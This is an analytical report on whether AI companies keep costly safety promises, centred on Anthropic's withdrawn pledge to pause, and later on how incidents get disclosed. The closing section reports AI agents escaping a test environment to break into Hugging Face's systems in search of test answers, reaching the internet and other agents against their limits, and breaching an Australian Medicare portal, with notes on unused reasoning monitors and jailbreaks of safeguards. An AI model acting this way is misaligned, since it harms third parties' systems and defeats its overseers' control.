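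This suggests that, in general, a brief opportunity threatens promises more than a lasting rise in the stakes does. An AI company that sees a six-month chance to overtake its rivals is like a firm in a temporary boom. But a company about to go bankrupt may break its word for a small gain, because it has little future trust to lose. Rotemberg and Saloner's model also suggests that people who want promises from AI companies could ask for less, since a modest promise may hold when the temptation is greatest and a demanding one would fail.

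### Could utilitarians rely on each other's word?

The promisers in these models are selfish. In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), D. H. Hodgson argued that people who care about everyone's welfare might do worse. He imagined a society of act utilitarians who never misjudge which act is best and know this about each other, and concluded that they could not rely on anything they told one another.

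An example from Pruss (2022), in *Utilitarianism and communication*, illustrates the argument. Alice and Bob are both perfect utilitarians. Bob has to take one of two paths, and only Alice knows which one has a man-eating lion on it. If Bob will believe her, she should tell him the truth. But if he will assume the opposite of whatever she says, she should lie, because the lie will also send him down the safe path. So Alice has a reason to be truthful only if she expects Bob to believe her, and Bob has a reason to believe her only if he expects her to be truthful. On Hodgson's reasoning, neither has an independent reason to do their part, so they can't communicate even though they want exactly the same thing.

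Promises involve the same circularity. Keeping a promise does good largely because someone is counting on it, but in this society he will count on it only if he thinks the promiser expects him to. MIT OpenCourseWare's ethics handout on Singer's *Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?* points out that act utilitarianism could still be true even if Hodgson is right. It would only follow that utilitarians should want people not to live by the theory all the time, which is close to Sidgwick's conclusion about secrecy.

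Peter Singer argued in a 1972 reply to Hodgson that a perfect utilitarian would hardly ever have a reason to lie to another. He also noticed that a question such as which bus to catch has one right answer and many wrong ones. A truthful answer is therefore more likely than a lie to get the listener onto the right bus, even if he has only a 50 per cent chance of believing it. But according to the handout, this advantage disappears when only two answers are possible, as in Bob's case.

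Singer also suggested that the value of truth-telling as a general practice would give each person a reason to support it. Hodgson had anticipated this argument. Someone who makes a habit of telling the truth to support the practice will sometimes tell it when a lie would do more good, and so has partly given up act utilitarianism. If he instead judges each case separately, he will notice that one lie does very little damage to the practice, and that almost any benefit will outweigh that damage.

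David Lewis answered Hodgson in the same year, in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness*. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he thought Hodgson had tacitly assumed that these utilitarians know nothing except what Hodgson's description of them includes. Real people know a great deal more. Bob might know, for instance, that the people around him have nearly always told the truth about lions. (Lewis was not defending his own theory. As Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains, he rejected consequentialism.)

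Adrian Piper is not persuaded, and argues in *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider* that no consistent version of Hodgson's society is possible if everyone knows that everyone else is a utilitarian. She thinks that once they all judge each act afresh, they can no longer rely on habits they formed before they did so.

Lewis seems to have the stronger argument about ordinary truth-telling. When two people want to coordinate and have several ways to do it, they can settle on whichever one stands out to both of them. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, credits this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling and explains that anything in the players' surroundings or history can lead them to the same solution. A long history of honest speech would be enough, and neither Alice nor Bob would gain by departing from it.

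Hodgson's doubts are harder to dismiss when keeping a promise would mean giving up something important. Singer thought that a utilitarian's promise could work as a sincere prediction that she will do something because she now believes it will be best, unless that changes. The handout's reply is that a prediction is less useful than a promise. Predicting something doesn't oblige anyone to make it happen. People ask for promises largely to protect themselves in case circumstances change, and that is when Singer's utilitarian reconsiders. Bob can trust what Alice tells him about the lion, but if she has promised to go with him and then learns that she could save fifty strangers by staying at home, he should expect her to stay.

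### Giving up options and posting bonds

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, looked for ways to make a promise credible by changing what the promiser can do or stands to gain. He observed that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. This right is useful because few people would lend money to a company they could not sue. Promises are harder to make credible when no court will enforce them. A kidnapper might like to release his victim, but the victim can't make him believe a promise not to go to the police. Schelling suggested that the victim could confess to an act that would expose him to blackmail, or commit one in front of the kidnapper.

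The surest way to make a promise credible is to make it impossible to break. Two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes may have to make the island useless. A time lock on a bank vault protects the manager from threats because he can't open the vault, however frightened he is. An AI company could similarly delete the only copy of a model it had promised never to use, but its engineers would still know how to build another. Giving up an option works only if it can't be recovered, and people will spend more to recover a more valuable option.

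If the promiser can't remove the option of breaking his promise, he can make it expensive by posting a bond, a sum he forfeits if he breaks his word. In the earlier example he gains 20 by breaking the promise and loses trust worth 9, so he needs a bond of at least 11. If he has only a 50 per cent chance of being caught, he needs a bond of 31, because the bond and the trust are then worth 40 together and he expects to lose half of that. For a gain of 1,000 and certain detection he would need 991, which may be more than he owns. If he thinks that keeping the promise will get everyone killed, losing money will not deter him.

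The other people involved can also cancel the penalty. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The bet is meant to force the seller to accept $16,000, but the seller can offer the third party a small sum to call it off. The third party will probably agree, because otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and he will get nothing. A promiser can make cancellation harder by placing the bet with many people, or with an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating.

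Posting a large bond is also unattractive to an honest promiser who might fail through bad luck. *Compensating Commitments* (Abramowicz and Ayres, 2010) proposes that he sell the right to collect the forfeit. In its example, a dieter has a 40 per cent chance of losing thirty pounds if he puts $10,000 at risk. Someone should be willing to pay him almost $6,000 in advance for the 60 per cent chance of receiving the $10,000. He keeps this payment whatever happens, so his incentive to lose the weight is as strong as before. The price also shows how likely buyers think failure is. If they will pay $9,000 for the right to collect $10,000 when a company breaks its promise, they think it will probably break it. But the buyers then profit from a broken promise, which gives them a reason to encourage one.

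Schelling also recommended dividing a large agreement into small steps. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. After one gives, the other may keep his money. If they take turns making small donations, neither risks more than one donation at a time, and both can see what they would lose by stopping. But some acts can't be divided. A company can't publish a hundredth of a dangerous model to see whether its rivals keep their side of the bargain. Sobel's models also suggest that someone may keep every small promise because he is waiting to break a large one.

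### Letting someone else decide

Schelling's buyer could instead send an agent whose board of directors has told him to pay no more than $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. Arguing with the agent won't help the seller, because the agent has no power to raise the offer. An agent may also have his own reasons to stand firm. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a driver can, because it has to protect its reputation for all its future cases. An AI company might likewise give outsiders the power to decide whether it may release a model.

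This moves the problem to the agent, since someone may persuade or replace him. If he shares the company's fears and goals, he is likely to find the same argument for an exception convincing. In Yudkowsky's AI-box games, the gatekeeper's only task was to refuse to release the AI, yet three of the five gatekeepers released it. An agent who doesn't share the company's fears may hold out longer, but the people who appointed him may then dismiss him or change his instructions. Schelling's buyer was safe only because his directors could not meet, and in an emergency most boards would find a way to meet.

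### Becoming someone who keeps promises

The philosopher David Gauthier proposed that people change themselves rather than their circumstances. Other people exclude known cheats from profitable agreements. Gauthier thought we are too "translucent" to take the most profitable course, which would be to seem trustworthy and cheat anyway, because others can sometimes see our real intentions. It is therefore in our interest to be trustworthy. He added that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when a particular act leaves us worse off.

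Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, objected that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. He imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to explode a bomb that would kill them both. The other sensibly protects himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. This works until the bomber, in a momentary lapse after a rescue party has landed on the beach, threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The obvious response is to hand it over, but a person whose disposition is completely settled will refuse and die.

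Gauthier revised his theory to avoid such results, so that it is rational to act on a disposition only if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. Parfit replied that the disposition might have saved the islander's life in the past, and then he would still have to die for the coconut. Gauthier could say instead that a disposition must be useful at the time one acts on it. But trustworthiness is most useful while other people are deciding whether to make an agreement. Once they have done their part, someone who can break his promise secretly and quickly would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break it.

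Parfit was arguing about what is rational, but in practice many people keep promises that they would profit from breaking, and others can trust them if they can recognise them. High stakes put more strain on a settled character than Gauthier's examples do. His promiser is tempted only by self-interest, whereas someone who thinks that humanity is in danger can tell himself that breaking his word is morally right. In an organisation, the trustworthy person who made the promise may also have left by the time keeping it requires a sacrifice.

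### Escape clauses and promises that nobody can revise

Someone who knows he would give way under extreme pressure can say so in advance. He might promise to hold back a model unless a reckless competitor is about to release something worse, which is roughly the kind of exception Anthropic has written into its safety framework. If he later uses the exception as he described it, he has not broken his word. Listeners may also find a promise with a stated limit easier to believe than an unconditional one.

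*A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) gives some theoretical support to this kind of flexibility. It models a long-lived player who learns something about the current situation, announces what he will do, and then acts. He can build a reputation for doing what he announces even though his actions vary. This reputation secures him a high payoff if the people he deals with are unsure which actions are currently open to him, but it may bring him little if they already know.

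An escape clause fails when it covers too much. Schelling's warning about threats also applies to promises. Any loophole that others can see makes a commitment less believable, so the terms should refer to things that everyone can observe. He cites an American agency that in 1950 offered larger aid allotments to European countries with sound economic policies and smaller ones to the rest. It had not worked out what each country would otherwise have received, so nobody could have checked whether it had rewarded or penalised anyone, and the plan was not very convincing. A company that reserves the right to drop a safeguard "in an emergency" has the same problem if it decides for itself what counts as an emergency, and it will be tempted to see one when the stakes are high.

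Removing the exceptions to make the promise truly irrevocable could itself be a disaster. Parfit's islander dies because he can't change his mind. In Schelling's example, a buyer and a seller each mail a final, binding offer before receiving the other's. The buyer has committed himself to $16,000 and the seller to $19,000, so there is no sale, although both would have preferred one. Two AI companies that had each sworn never to slow down until the other did would be stuck in the same way, with much worse consequences. A company might also bind itself never to build a more capable model, and then discover that it needed one to defend against an attack.

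Suppose the ability to make a binding promise is worth 10, because of the agreements it makes possible, but there is a 1 per cent chance that keeping the promise will lead to a loss of 5,000. The expected loss is 50, so the promise is not worth making. A person who expects very high stakes needs a binding promise more, because others have more reason to doubt him, but he also has more to lose by making one.

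A promise can allow for changes without letting the promiser drop it whenever he likes. The person who received the promise can usually release the promiser from it, as a lender does when he agrees to extend a loan. A promise to the public is harder to revise this way, because no single person can speak for everyone who relied on it. A company could name an outside body that must consent to any change, or promise to publish its reasons and wait 90 days before a change takes effect. The delay would make a brief opportunity of the kind that Rotemberg and Saloner's firms faced much less tempting, but it would also stop the company from responding quickly to a real emergency.

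## Whether AI companies keep promises when keeping them is costly

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, promised to stop building more capable models if it could not keep them safe. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, before it ever had to act on it. In theory, a self-interested company breaks its word once the gain from doing so exceeds the value of being trusted. Anthropic's promise is a good test of whether AI companies behave this way because it was specific and potentially very expensive, and the people who withdrew it explained their reasons at length.

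### The promise to pause

The promise appeared in the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, which is a company's published policy on which AI capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on laboratory precautions for dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if, for example, it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths. Each higher level required stronger protection against misuse and theft.

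Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with these requirements, and to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. It expected the level 3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic said it was adopting its policy unilaterally and called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

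The policy left Anthropic two ways to escape its commitments. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help govern the company, though Anthropic expected most amendments to be incremental. Anthropic might also loosen the restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, if AI could help to stop it. It would then consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible. Anthropic added in a footnote that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose such a risk.

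*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic broadened the emergency clause in the second version of its policy. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then press the US government to regulate. The exception had previously required a rogue state, but now a careless competitor was enough. OpenAI added a similar exception to its safety framework in April 2025.

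Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by calling itself a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic had put the exception to this commitment in a footnote, so someone who read only the summary would not have learned about it.

Anthropic also changed some smaller promises as they were coming due. It had said it would define the tests for level 4 before training a level 3 model, but dropped this commitment in March 2025. In May 2025, the month it switched on its level 3 safeguards, it amended the security standard so that the company no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It explained that the few employees capable of such a theft added little to the risks the standard was meant to reduce. Anthropic published its reasons for both changes, and they may have been good,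 but each change made the policy easier to comply with.

### Why Anthropic removed it

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic said it could no longer commit to its full list of safeguards alone. It gave a collective-action problem as its reason, since the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

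Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had expected that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, it could clearly show the world that AI had become dangerous. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Governments had also moved slowly, and while the level 3 safeguards had been affordable, the higher ones might be impossible for a single company to put in place. Anthropic cited a RAND report, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was not currently possible. The company could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

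Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave the fullest defence. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to meet the security requirements by then without something like a pause, which could last years.

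If Anthropic declared that one of its models had crossed a threshold, its policy would require a pause that could badly damage the company, with little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

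A company that has promised to do something burdensome if a model crosses a threshold has a reason to misreport whether the model has crossed it. Suppose the evidence suggests a 60 per cent chance that it has. The company will probably accept that the threshold has been crossed if the promise then requires a month of extra work, but will probably ask for another test if it requires stopping for two years.

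Anthropic could instead have kept the promise and let someone with no stake in the company decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Dropping the promise also leaves some of the pressure in place, since admitting that a model is very dangerous could still bring lawsuits, new laws and lost customers.

Karnofsky also argued that one company pausing alone would do little good. He thought that while the evidence remained ambiguous, a company that stopped to raise the alarm would look deluded, and its rivals would find it easier to hire and raise money. He compared the situation to a race in which the leader is the most credible person to propose a draw. He accepted that pausing alone might be right in some future circumstances, and had written a private document about them, but he was not confident he could specify them well enough for a binding rule.

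Some people asked why Anthropic had not kept the promise until it needed the escape clause. Karnofsky answered that its teams could not sensibly work towards two incompatible sets of goals. He also thought that a change at the last possible moment would send a worse signal to other companies, and that this moment might come fairly soon. Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise before it applied, but partly because its leaders thought it might soon apply, which makes the timing look less reassuring.

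One commenter was astonished that people had written long replies to Karnofsky without mentioning the financial interest in Anthropic that he has through his marriage. That interest is a reason to look for support for his arguments from people with nothing to gain, though it does not make the arguments wrong.

### What replaced it

The new policy separates Anthropic's plans for itself, which it intends to follow regardless of what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to maintain its level 3 protections. It will also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals it calls "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months. In the Risk Reports, it must acknowledge serious risks from its own models, even if it thinks they add little to the risks from other companies' models.

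Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have anything similar, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument about its own models, Anthropic will delay until it at least matches their precautions. Both promises depend on information about rivals, which Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack.

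Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy began with strict safeguards, which the company could relax if others did not adopt them. The new policy begins with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic strengthens if others do so or if it has a clear lead. Two equally cautious companies could each wait for evidence that the other had acted first.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the two promises do not cover, and described this as mostly a clarification. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports.

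A change in July is harder to assess. Both promises to delay apply only to a "highly capable" model, which version 3.0 defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, probably because of automated research. A model does not qualify on the second ground if AI dramatically speeds up progress but other factors offset the gain, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

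Anthropic explained that it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that this has been hard to define. That is plausible, but it means the company is still rewriting the conditions for its promises as its models become more capable.

Anthropic has met at least one of the new goals. In February, it set a goal that by January 2027 it would be better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with what paid outsiders had found over several months. The goal was not trivial, since Anthropic was initially only moderately confident of succeeding. But the company set the goal and assessed the result itself, and did not have to give up a product to achieve it.

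### A broken promise, or a revised policy?

Karnofsky rejected the idea that loosening the policy was dishonourable, because Anthropic had always been able to revise it and he had thought of the original as a first attempt. He accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did to resist the Sirens, and that the company was responsible for that impression. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that he did not think the company was making any kind of U-turn.

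Oliver Habryka gave a different account in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Many of these conversations began when he complained that Anthropic had broken an earlier promise not to advance the state of AI capabilities. Employees disputed this, contrasted any vague assurances about capabilities with the policy's explicit commitment, and told him he should hold Anthropic to that commitment. Some also said that the company would pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Habryka thought such protection was unachievable and predicted that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements he had found clear and consistent.

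Habryka's main written evidence is an exchange with Anthropic's Evan Hubinger. A critic had complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear, quoted the promise, and said the critic obviously hadn't read the policy. In his post *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger had welcomed campaigns for a pause but thought that they lacked a coherent proposal and that good policies of this kind could supply one.

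After the change, Hubinger said that Habryka had misunderstood the exchange. He said the critic had claimed that the policy did not state its conditions, when it did, and that whether Anthropic might later change them was a separate question. He added that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by becoming law, which now looked extremely unlikely, so people should put less faith in that plan. Habryka compared the episode to a website assuring a worried user that its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changing the policy a week later and sharing them.

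Hubinger is right about what the policy stated. But the critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, and that depended on whether its leaders would still want to when the time came. Hubinger's reply was misleading if he knew they might well change their minds, and an honest mistake if he expected them to keep the promise, but the exchange does not show which it was.

Well before version 3.0, a commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* wrote that Anthropic's presentation had misled the AI safety community, because the policy did not strictly require a pause. But another commenter, on Karnofsky's post, said that many people had relied on the promise, even in choosing their careers. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in this, but was surprised at how few people had specified who promised what and who relied on it. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic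 employee who preferred the new policy, said that many employees had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. Thomas admitted doing this too, and thought it deserved criticism.

Anthropic therefore revised its policy openly, but it also broke a promise. It followed its own procedure for amendments and published its reasons. But it had asked people to trust it because it would stop if necessary, and it withdrew that assurance when stopping began to look both likely and expensive. It announced the new version on the day it took effect, so the public had no warning. A company that wanted the freedom to reconsider could have said in the first sentence of the policy that it would pause only if its leaders still thought this wise.

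Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thought people should hold the company to account for breaking its word. These views are compatible, because someone can make a foolish promise, have good reasons to break it, and still deserve less trust the next time.

Williams and Freund, writing from outside the company, had mixed views. Their first reaction was rather negative, because they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They thought a pause would have been a credible warning, and that a report of high risk will not get the same attention. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own policies without adopting the new reports. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and on balance they preferred honesty about this to a promise it would not keep. They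 argued that, by its own logic, Anthropic should do more to push for regulation, and that it could have made other binding promises without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

### Costs that Anthropic did accept

Anthropic kept its promise to introduce level 3 safeguards, which are meant to stop people from using Claude to make biological and some other weapons. Karnofsky describes a long effort involving many departments. The company had to build filters into its products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get its partners to apply the same rules. He believes Anthropic would not have done all this without something like the policy.

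It is less clear how much protection these safeguards provide. Habryka estimated that someone could get around any model's safeguards in about ten hours, though he said he might be wrong. Others replied that his example involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's safeguards weren't meant to cover. One of the people behind that example said their team had later got past the biological filters too, after roughly 40 hours of work, and that the flaw they reported had since been fixed. Keeping the promise took money and effort, but it never required Anthropic to stop competing.

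A dispute with the Pentagon cost Anthropic more. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. When Anthropic did not back down, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

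Anthropic's refusal counts against the view that it gives up its principles whenever keeping them would hurt the company. It refused even though it could have reasoned, as it did about the pause, that the Pentagon would buy from a less careful company and that Anthropic would lose its influence. But the refusal differed from a pause in important ways. Anthropic was defending a limit on how a customer could use its product now, and did not have to stop developing AI. The refusal also won it admirers, including some who had criticised its new safety policy.

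On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the center accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the statement's organisers cited Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. The delay was for six weeks, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, but chief executive Dario Amodei said it could be longer if he was not satisfied with progress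 by January.

This is a real delay by a company that had just given up its obligation to pause. But it applies only to the model's general release, while the old promise also covered training. It is also unclear how much the delay will cost the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to do the company much harm. Anthropic may also have announced the delay partly in response to the criticism. If so, public pressure can get a company to act cautiously without a binding promise, at least when caution costs it fairly little.

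Amodei also asked for rules that would bind every company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. These proposals partly answer the complaint that Anthropic was not pushing hard enough for regulation.

### Promises by other companies

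In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far for research into controlling AI much smarter than people, over four years. Computing power became more valuable to OpenAI as demand for its products grew. In May 2024 the two leaders of the team responsible for the research left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised share. The pledge had no yearly schedule and outsiders had no way to check it, so OpenAI could fall short without having to announce it.

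At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. This promise was easy to keep, since a company could do so by writing a document. By Williams and Freund's count in early 2026, only twelve companies had published such frameworks, so at least four of the original sixteen had not.

The companies in Seoul also made a more demanding promise, that in extreme cases they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Anthropic was one of those companies, and its new policy is hard to reconcile with that promise because it no longer commits to stopping in such cases regardless of what its rivals do.

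In a broader study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues examined eight promises that companies had made to the White House, beginning in July 2023. They wrote a detailed scoring guide for each promise and used it to rate sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven scored zero.

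These scores measure public evidence that companies kept their promises. A company might have excellent security and say nothing about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. So a company that scored zero may have kept its promises, but outsiders had no good reason to think so.

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Outcome | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are not ready (2023) | Possibly years of delay while rivals advance | Withdrawn before it applied | Announced with reasons on the day it took effect |
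| Anthropic: introduce level 3 safeguards (2023) | Work across the company and some blocked customers | Kept, after Anthropic narrowed the security standard | Change recorded in the policy |
| Anthropic: improve its own attacks on its safeguards (2026) | Research time | Completed early, by its own assessment | Result published within two weeks |
| Anthropic: restrict military uses of Claude | Designation as a supply-chain risk | Held firm | Not needed |
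| OpenAI: a fifth of its computing power for safety research (2023) | Computing power that its products could use | Reportedly unmet when the team was dissolved | None at the time |
| Seoul companies: publish safety frameworks (2024) | Staff time | At least four of sixteen missing in early 2026 | No common procedure |
| White House promises (from 2023) | Varied | Public evidence for a little over half, on average | No common procedure |

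### Do promises fail when they matter most?

After the change, Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could recall, AI companies had broken all but one of their promises to do something safe and expensive later. There is some support for this in the two promises that would have taken the most from companies' main business. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and OpenAI apparently did not keep its pledge of computing power while the team existed. Karnofsky, who knows the industry well, wrote that he did not believe any leading AI company would pause or significantly slow down on its own because of such a policy.

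Yudkowsky's claim is still too strong. Anthropic introduced the level 3 safeguards at some expense, and it accepted a serious penalty in the Pentagon dispute. Companies also broke promises that were easy to keep, such as publishing a document by a certain date. Some promises may fail because nobody checks them or because the staff who cared about them leave, whatever the stakes.

Anthropic's case also has two explanations that are hard to tell apart. The company may have given in to temptation when the promise became too expensive. Or, as Karnofsky holds, the promise may have been badly designed and would have cost a great deal without making anyone much safer. Under either explanation, Anthropic would drop the promise as the thresholds came closer. But if Karnofsky is right, the company should still accept large costs when the benefit to safety is clear, whereas if it gave in to temptation,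 it will find a reason to avoid those costs too.

The sample is also biased, because broken promises are more newsworthy than kept ones. Suppose companies made 50 promises that were costly to keep, and kept 40 of them. If the press reported all 10 failures but only one in ten of the successes, readers would hear of 10 broken promises and 4 kept ones. They would conclude that companies break 71 per cent of such promises, when the true figure was 20 per cent.

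Other biases make companies look better than they are. A company decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it can avoid breaking a promise by concluding that the promise does not yet apply. It can also promise only what it expects to be easy. A company that makes fewer promises also has fewer to break. Anthropic appears so often in this record partly because it made more promises, and more specific ones, than most of its rivals.

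Better evidence would require a list of promises drawn up in advance, an estimate of how much a company would lose by keeping each one, and an outsider to decide when each applied. Researchers could then compare how often companies kept promises when they had little to lose and when they had a lot to lose. The most informative case would be a company that reached a threshold without the required safeguards while a rival was about to overtake it. Anthropic's decision in January will be a similar but weaker test. It will be more informative if the work on safeguards is unfinished and a competitor has just released something better.

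## When AI companies hold back bad news

Anthropic published both its promise to pause and the later withdrawal of that promise, so anyone could see the change. But when a model misbehaves during testing, the company may be the only one that knows, and it decides whether and when to tell others. In 2026 several companies admitted that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI, like OpenAI, disclosed incidents months after they happened.

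When a company reports an incident late, it may not have known about the incident, or it may have known and delayed. It may also have chosen not to tell anyone, or said something false. Claiming that a company chose silence or said something false requires evidence of what its people knew and intended, such as an internal message or an admission. A long gap between an incident and its publication is not enough, because the company may not have known about the incident during that time.

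### Incidents that came to light late

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack software, the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the intrusion began around 10 July and lasted several days. Hugging Face reported it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the next day its investigators linked their findings to Hugging Face. OpenAI notified the company and announced its involvement on 21 July. It published a full technical report on 26 August, the same day two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour.

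On this account, OpenAI did not know about the attack as it happened, and told the public a day after working out that its models were responsible. The New York Times gave a different account. Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, wrote that OpenAI was unaware of the attack until Hugging Face informed it weeks later. "Weeks" is hard to reconcile with the dates, since only 11 days separate 10 July from OpenAI's announcement. But Hugging Face's public report on 16 July may well have helped OpenAI link the attack to its models.

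In late May, about six weeks before the attack, a team inside OpenAI noticed an agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet when it was not supposed to. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp how significant this was. They fixed the problem and let the tests resume. OpenAI has since accepted that some of the early signals should have led to a faster response. The company failed to pass on bad news to the people who could have stopped the tests, but there is no evidence that anyone meant to hide it.

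OpenAI's ignorance also depended on where it had chosen to look. It already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and ran it on many training runs, but not on these tests. By OpenAI's own estimate, the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI probably wasn't avoiding knowledge on purpose, since it used the monitors widely elsewhere. But a company that doesn't look can truthfully say it didn't know, so that excuse is much better when the company has made a serious effort to find out.

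The breach of an Australian government website involved a longer delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The agency first saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness in its system on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email, and the government announced it on 24 September.

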